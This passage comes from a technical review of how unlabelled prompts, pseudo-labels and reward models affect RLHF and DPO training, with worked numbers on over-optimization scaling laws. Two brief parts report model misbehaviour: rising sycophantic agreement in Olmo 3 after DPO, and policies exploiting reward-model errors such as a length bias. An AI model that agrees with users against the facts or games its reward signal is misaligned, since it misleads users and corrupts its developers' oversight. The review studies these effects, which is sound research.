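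Two further runs would help explain the gain. One would add a random 10% of the new prompts to show how much the selection matters. The other would give more weight to the lowest-scoring prompts in the original million. If that worked just as well, the gain would come from concentrating on difficult prompts, and the developers would not have needed new ones.

### Which of the new prompts held training back

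Shen and colleagues also looked at what kinds of prompts the selection removed. They generated five responses to each prompt and measured the edit distance between them, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. A large distance means the responses differ in obvious ways, such as style or structure. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can be much closer, differing in only one wrong number.

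Without the correct answer, the generative reward model distinguished responses that differed greatly but gave nearly the same score to those that differed only slightly. With the correct answer, it could detect the small differences too, and the programs that checked answers did this even better. On creative writing and role-play, the policy could therefore get high scores by learning crude differences, and its responses became less varied as it did.

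Pre-PPO removed many of these prompts, along with mathematics and logic prompts on which the policy already scored well. Restoring the mathematics and logic prompts improved the results slightly, so the prompts that hindered training seem to have been those without a correct answer, where the reward model distinguished least well between good and bad responses.

The prompts that could safely be put back had no preference labels, but they did come with correct answers. Those answers give the policy information that isn't in the preference data, so the gain from these prompts does not show that a reward model can get more out of the same human comparisons. The GSM8K experiment by Ivison and colleagues is better evidence on that point, because the reward model scored the policy's answers during PPO without an answer key.

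### The judge matters when the prompts stay the same

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) kept the new prompts fixed and varied the judge. It used online DPO to train policies to write stories. The judges learned from about 21,800 labelled pairs of Reddit stories. The policies then wrote stories for a separate set of prompts that excluded any in the labelled collection. Each step used 192 prompts, so a typical run of 460 steps processed about 88,000 prompts, roughly four for every labelled pair.

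A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the labelled pairs was far more useful than the same model without that training. Raychev and colleagues rated the policies on an Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a single number. With judges that gave a verdict straight away, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the trained judge and at 476 with the untrained one. Larger judges were generally better still, even when they were larger than the policy. The prompts were the same throughout, so their value must have depended heavily on the quality of the labels.

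The ratings probably exaggerate the difference. They came from a 32-billion-parameter model that had also labelled the judges' training pairs, so the judges had learned to match the preferences of the model that later rated the policies. That model agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of story pairs, but no human checked its ratings of the new stories. The experiment also didn't include a run on the labelled prompts, so it can't show how much the new prompts contributed.

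### Prompts in recent open recipes

In its reinforcement learning stage, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, takes its prompts from HH-RLHF but ignores that dataset's responses and human judgements. The policy generates its own responses, and an existing open reward model scores them. The recipe uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the rewards apply to the policy's own responses rather than to a fixed set of pairs.

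The developers also considered other prompts. These were in sufficient supply, but the reward model could not score the responses to them well enough. HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, had broader and more complex instructions, and the reward model did not score the policy's responses to them consistently. This made the dataset unsuitable, even though its preferred and rejected responses had the largest average difference in score. Prompts that combined several detailed requirements, or that asked the model to act as an agent, were unsuitable for the same reason.

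HelpSteer3 works for other developers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a recipe from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses it for reinforcement learning together with prompts from Chatbot Arena and a set of artificial safety prompts. The reward model is a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The dataset comes from an earlier recipe, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which reports that the reward model was trained on data from the same three sources. The policy therefore mostly generates new responses to the kinds of prompts that the reward model saw with labels in training. This familiarity or the reward model's size could explain why HelpSteer3 caused less trouble here than it did for *Rufus-Air*.

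*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers rely more on DPO. They train the models first on demonstrations, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning that uses rewards a program can check. Reinforcement learning improved the models more after DPO than directly after the demonstrations, so the developers had reason to keep both DPO and reinforcement learning.

Most of Olmo 3's preference labels come from models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the composition of Olmo 3's DPO data. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred response comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, following the delta learning method of Geng and colleagues. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.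 Because these labels cost so little, developers can use DPO on almost any prompt without first training a reward model on human comparisons.

Automatic labels can have side effects, though. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with the user even when it shouldn't, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. The rate was lower after training on only the GPT-judged pairs than after training on only the pairs labelled by model size. Labelling by model size can evidently pass on habits unrelated to answer quality, and applying it to more prompts would not remove them.

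None of these recipes compares training on new prompts with an equal amount of training on labelled ones. The recipes are evidence of what developers consider practical. The *Rufus-Air* team's experience fits the finding by Ivison and colleagues that a reward model has trouble with prompts unlike its training data.

### Combinations that helped

The table sets out the tests in which researchers changed the policy's prompts or followed a policy through a large number of them.

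| Study | New prompts | Source of rewards | What the researchers tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | Same task as the labelled data | Reward model trained on that task | The same task | Almost none |
| Hou and colleagues | Conversation, mathematics and code | Reward model trained on similar data | Mainly reasoning | Early gain, then a plateau |
| Ivison and colleagues | Word problems | Reward model five times the policy's size | Similar word problems | Clear gain |
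| Ivison and colleagues | Broad mix | Reward model | Eleven benchmarks | None with Llama 2, large loss with Llama 3 |
| Shen and colleagues | Five million, unselected | Reward model and answer checks | Wide range of skills | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Lowest-scoring 10% of these | Reward model and answer checks | Wide range of skills | Gain of about one point |

New prompts helped when they gave the policy practice it lacked and the rewards were good enough to guide it. The posts that Swamy and colleagues added did not meet the first condition, because the policy already had plenty of practice at summarising. Many of ByteDance's creative-writing prompts did not meet the second. The word problems met both, and Shen and colleagues used a selection method to try to find other prompts that did.

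The further a prompt is from the labelled data, the more the policy may learn from it, but the less likely the reward model is to score the responses correctly. A reward model trained on a wider range of comparisons, or initialised from a stronger network, can stay accurate on less familiar prompts. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer avoids the problem.

The result also depends on the choice of test. A policy can improve a lot at word problems and still gain little on an average of 11 benchmarks. If only one of the 11 tests this skill, a 16-point gain on it raises the average by about 1.5 points, and small losses on the others can cancel that. The value of new prompts therefore depends on what users will ask. A developer whose users mostly send word problems would care much more about the GSM8K result than about the average.

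This pattern comes from a few experiments that differ in many other ways. Only Ivison and colleagues tried both narrow and broad sets of prompts, and nobody has kept the reward model fixed while gradually moving the prompts further from the labelled data.

### The missing comparison with DPO

Where new prompts helped, these experiments don't show that they helped RLHF more than they would have helped DPO. Shen and colleagues used only PPO. Hou and colleagues used PPO and GRPO, which gave similar results. Ivison and colleagues used only PPO in their prompt experiments. A DPO policy trained on labelled answers to the same word problems might have improved just as much, but they didn't train one.

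Swamy et al. and Raychev et al. used the DPO loss on new prompts, but the labels always came from a separate model. Their experiments do not show whether the policy could have labelled the responses itself.

An experiment on that question would need four runs, all starting from the same policy and the same comparisons. Two would use a separate reward model as the labeller, one on the old prompts alone and one with new prompts added. The other two would do the same with the policy's implicit reward. The advantage of having a separate reward model for new prompts would then be

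(gain from new prompts with the reward model's labels) − (gain from new prompts with the policy's own labels)

Suppose that new prompts raise the win rate from 56% to 60% when the reward model supplies the labels, and from 53% to 55% when the policy does. The reward model is then ahead by 5 points with the larger set of prompts, but it was already ahead by 3 without the new prompts, so they account for only 2 points of the lead.

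Published experiments cover parts of this design. Swamy and colleagues did both of the reward-model runs. Kim and colleagues let a policy label new prompts, and Lin and colleagues compared the two labellers on new prompts, but neither study included matching runs on the old prompts.

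## How errors in the reward model limit the gain

ByteDance added five million new prompts and saw no overall gain, although the error bound by Li and colleagues implies that extra unlabelled data can never do harm. A policy trained on pseudo-labels learns the labeller's mistakes along with its correct judgements. More data can cancel out some of these mistakes but makes the policy learn others more thoroughly.

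### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a policy has to learn whether people prefer short or long summaries. In truth, short summaries are better by 0.3 points on average. A reward model scores one short and one long summary of each of n posts, and the policy learns to write whichever kind scores higher on average.

If the reward model's errors are independent from post to post, they average out. If the error in each measured gap has a standard deviation of 3 points, the error in the average gap over n posts has a standard deviation of 3/√n. With 100 posts this is 0.3, and the policy learns the wrong lesson 16% of the time. With 10,000 posts it is 0.03, and the policy almost never does.

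Suppose the reward model also scores every long summary 0.5 points too high. The measured gap then averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, in favour of long summaries. With 100 posts, the policy still has a 25% chance of learning to write short ones, because the random errors sometimes outweigh the bias. Increasing the number of posts to 10,000 makes the result worse, because it reduces that chance to almost zero.

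Few of a reward model's errors are independent in this way. If an annotator misreads one summary, a reward model trained on that label may repeat the mistake on every similar summary. If the labelled pairs favour long summaries by chance, a million pseudo-labels will favour them too. More human comparisons would correct this error, but more pseudo-labels from the same model would not.

Independent errors cause a different problem when training selects the highest-scoring responses, because some of those responses score well by luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this. If a score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, and both follow bell curves, then a response that scores s points above average has an expected true quality of

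s · Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

above average. If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, but the other half is real, so selecting for higher scores still improves the responses.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as its scores rise. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

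### How over-optimization was measured

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far they could optimise a policy before this happens. Having people judge enough responses would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and checked the policy's responses with the gold model.

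The small model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score fitted these curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The β here is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. A larger α makes the gain rise faster, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, which takes about 150 responses per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

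Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it successfully predicted the results for 60,000. They attribute the downturn mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation.

More comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

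The KL penalty didn't solve the problem. In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

PPO generates new responses at every step, so a longer run uses more unlabelled data and usually also moves the policy further from where it started. Once the policy has passed the peak, further training makes it worse, however many new prompts the developers have. The decline could start sooner with human judges, because the gold model and the small reward models were all built on GPT-3 networks and may have shared errors that this experiment could not detect.

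### Over-optimization in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

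As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL penalty, they often did best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of the first pass. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods, and the largest model was less prone to it than the smallest. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this rise and fall is common among direct methods.

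These policies were trained only on labelled pairs, so over-optimization doesn't require unlabelled data either. The DPO loss does little to constrain responses outside those pairs, as expected from the coverage argument.

Self-labelling can add to the problem. When DPO fits its data exactly, each self-labelled round has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, so it moves the policy further along the curve. This helps until the policy reaches the peak and does harm after that, which may partly explain why DICE's gains ended after about three rounds.

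Correcting for length, as DICE does, is not enough to prevent the decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell. They suggest the correction may even have made over-optimization worse. A policy can also exploit other biases, which are harder to notice than length.

They also found that the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the quality of the policy poorly, and that the two were essentially unrelated among models of the same size. A method that improves a labeller's accuracy may therefore not improve the policy, so its effect on the policy needs to be tested separately.

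### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

The newest measurements concern how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start with a theoretical limit. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the policy's KL divergence from the reference, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

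where σ is the spread of true rewards among responses. The fraction p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt.

The part with M comes from the number of responses the policy can choose from. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

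This limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 0.01, it is 3.3σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ for a million, an increase of only 37% for a hundred times as many comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit also stops rising once the KL divergence reaches 5.3. Moving the policy further brings no guaranteed benefit and gives it more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

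The number of unlabelled examples doesn't appear in the formula. The limit holds for any way of using the comparisons, including training on any number of pseudo-labels derived from them. But the proof assumes that each response's reward is independent of the others, so comparing two responses gives no information about other responses. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to responses that weren't compared. The formula is therefore better evidence for the general shape of the curve than for a strict limit on what pseudo-labels can add.

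Aouad and colleagues tested the shape with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those pairs. They used each trained model to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score.

For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. For the two larger models, √(log M) had a clearer advantage.

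Random labelling errors did not change this result much. In another test, 33.6% of the gold model's labels were reversed, and the same curve still explained about 95% of the variation for the smallest model. Because the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, most of the reversed labels were probably on pairs of similar quality, so they may have done less damage than the percentage suggests.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 also increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. The gains may come as much from the variety of labelled prompts as from the number of labels, which would fit Hou and colleagues' finding that adding questions improves a reward model more than adding answers per question. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted the reference model's responses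 instead of training a policy.

### Retraining a reward model on its own confident labels

If the number of comparisons limits the reward model, one remedy is to use unlabelled data to improve the reward model itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, do this with a method called SSRM:

1. Train a reward model on a small set of labelled pairs.
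2. Use it to predict the preferred response in each unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs on which it gives its prediction a probability of at least 80%.
4. Combine these with the labelled pairs, train a new reward model on them from the original language model, and go back to step 2.

The threshold is essential to the method. According to He and colleagues, training on all the pseudo-labels would simply reproduce the first reward model.

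The experiment started with about 700,000 labelled pairs from eight datasets, with most of the labels hidden. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench after three rounds.

| Starting model | Share of labels used | Labelled pairs only | With pseudo-labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1/4 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1/16 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

The pseudo-labels closed about three-quarters of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and nearly nine-tenths for Llama. A Llama model trained on a quarter of the real labels, with no pseudo-labels, reached 83.7%. The pseudo-labels therefore helped roughly as much as another 131,000 real labels would have, at least on this benchmark.

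Filtering by confidence can remove errors on uncertain pairs, such as those with nearly equal scores, but it can't remove errors made with high confidence. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a reward model scores the longer one 2 points higher. Under Bradley–Terry, that gives the longer answer an 88% chance of winning. The pair passes the threshold, and the next model learns the same bias from it.

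The results for length are mixed. On RewardBench's "Chat Hard" section, which tends to favour shorter answers, Gemma's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 36.0% after training on the labelled pairs, and was still 35.7% after three rounds of pseudo-labelling. He et al. attribute the fall to a conflict with the ordinary chat section, which favours longer answers. Gemma reached only 37.5% when trained on all the real labels, so the bias was probably in the datasets or too hard for a small model to avoid. Llama's accuracy on the same section rose from 40.8% to 59.2% with pseudo-labels. A systematic error can evidently shrink if the model's confident labels on other pairs contradict it.

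He and colleagues also tested whether the better reward model leads to a better policy. They used the Gemma reward models from before and after pseudo-labelling to label the same data, then trained a Gemma 2B policy on each set of labels with DPO. Training raised the policy's MT-Bench score from 1.41 out of 10 to 1.76 with the earlier model's labels and to 2.29 with the later model's. This is direct evidence of a benefit, but for a very weak policy that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They also didn't train a policy on the real labels alone, so it is unclear whether developers would gain more from SSRM than from ordinary DPO.

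### Pseudo-labels for individual users

A reward model trained on everyone's judgements can be systematically wrong about a particular person, such as someone who prefers short answers when most people prefer long ones. Each user provides few comparisons, so unlabelled data could be especially valuable here. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had between 9 and 150 comparisons per user and a large shared pool of single responses. Its method gives the same response different pseudo-labels for different users.

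As with SSPO's threshold, labelling single responses requires scores that are comparable across prompts. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty during training,

[(r_w + r_l)/2]²

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and the loser. This pulls the average score of each pair toward zero. Scores of 101 and 100 for one prompt, for example, would move toward 0.5 and −0.5, and so would scores of 1 and 0 for another.

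PerSPL then uses each user's comparisons to estimate the probability that the user would prefer a response with a given score. It labels a response as a winner if this probability is above a threshold (0.6 to 0.9, depending on the dataset) and as a loser if it is below one minus that threshold. It ignores the rest, trains a new model on the labels and repeats the process.

In four tests on HelpSteer2 and TL;DR, adding pseudo-labels raised accuracy for users in the main training set by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points with the centring penalty, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty. The gain for new users was between 0 and 0.6 points, and it was clearly more than chance in only one of the four tests.

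Discarding uncertain labels was evidently much less useful than removing a systematic error from the scores. On HelpSteer2, lowering the confidence threshold to 0.5, which accepts nearly every response, reduced performance by only 0.2 points.

Xu and colleagues also tested PerSPL with 20% of the human labels reversed at random. Pseudo-labelling raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7% when the unlabelled responses came from the same language models as the labelled ones. The gain shrank as more of the unlabelled responses came from two other models, falling to 0.7 points when all of them did. Unlabelled data can therefore help a reward model overcome random errors in its training labels, but it helps less when the responses come from models not represented in the labelled data.

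The calibration can correct the level of a user's scores but not their order, because the estimated probability can't fall as the score rises. If the reward model ranks long answers higher for someone who prefers short ones, the estimated probability at best stays flat, and the method then doesn't use the responses. The calibration also averages over everything a user has judged, so it could miss a bias that affects only poems, for example.

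Nobody has shown that PerSPL leads to better policies, because Xu and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the reward model. They also started from an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on other people's comparisons, so the users' few labels were not the model's only source of information.

### New labels for a changing policy

Neither method adds human judgements during training, so neither provides a way to check whether the reward model stays accurate as the policy's responses change. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons, kept it fixed and used it to label a policy's responses for online DPO. In some tasks, its accuracy on the policy's current responses fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

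The D2PO method uses a small number of new labels to keep the reward model up to date. The reward model labels pairs of the policy's responses, and the policy trains on these pseudo-labels with online DPO. At regular intervals, an annotator labels a few of the policy's latest pairs, and the reward model trains on those labels. It never trains on its own pseudo-labels, so its mistakes don't feed back into it. In most of the tasks, D2PO used 1,600 labels at the start, 1,000 to 4,000 later, and 16,000 to 64,000 pseudo-labels.

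One task was to use as many of 30 common words as possible in a short answer. Online DPO with the fixed reward model scored 7.8. A policy trained directly on 5,600 labels, most of them collected during training, scored 16.2, so the timing of the labels mattered more than their number. Reusing each batch of labels 16 times instead of 4 cut that policy's score to 2.1. D2PO could make many more updates without this problem because it pseudo-labelled new responses, and it scored above 16.2.

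The better reward model led to better policies in most of these tests. With the same number of real labels, D2PO reached a higher final reward on two of the four artificial tasks and got to the maximum faster on a third, but showed no clear advantage in arithmetic. In a more realistic test, Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy on general instructions with 500 new labels from GPT-4. Its reward rose further with pseudo-labels than without them. On AlpacaEval 2, however, they found no consistent advantage. They suggest that the benchmark and their labels reward different qualities.

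They also tried using the policy's own implicit reward as the labeller. This failed to train properly on two of the artificial tasks and did poorly on a third, but worked best on the fourth. A separate model trained with DPO on the real labels alone did about as well as an ordinary reward model. Keeping the labeller's training separate from the pseudo-labels apparently mattered more here than whether its reward was implicit.

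Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough estimate of how much refreshing the reward model can help. If α and β stay the same and the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gain increases by βd log k. At the distance where a single reward model would reach its peak, four stages would more than double the gain. This estimate is probably optimistic, and refreshing only reduces the errors that arise as the policy's responses become unfamiliar to the reward model. Each new reward model still has random errors, so the policy will select some responses that score well by luck.

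How developers choose the pairs to label also affects which errors they can find. In most tasks, D2PO sent the annotator the pairs whose two scores were closest. A reward model that strongly favours length gives very different scores to answers that differ greatly in length, so those pairs would rarely reach the annotator. Random selection would include more of them, and Singhal and colleagues found that it generally worked about as well as choosing the closest scores. Neither method helps if the annotators also favour long answers, because the new labels then contain the same bias.
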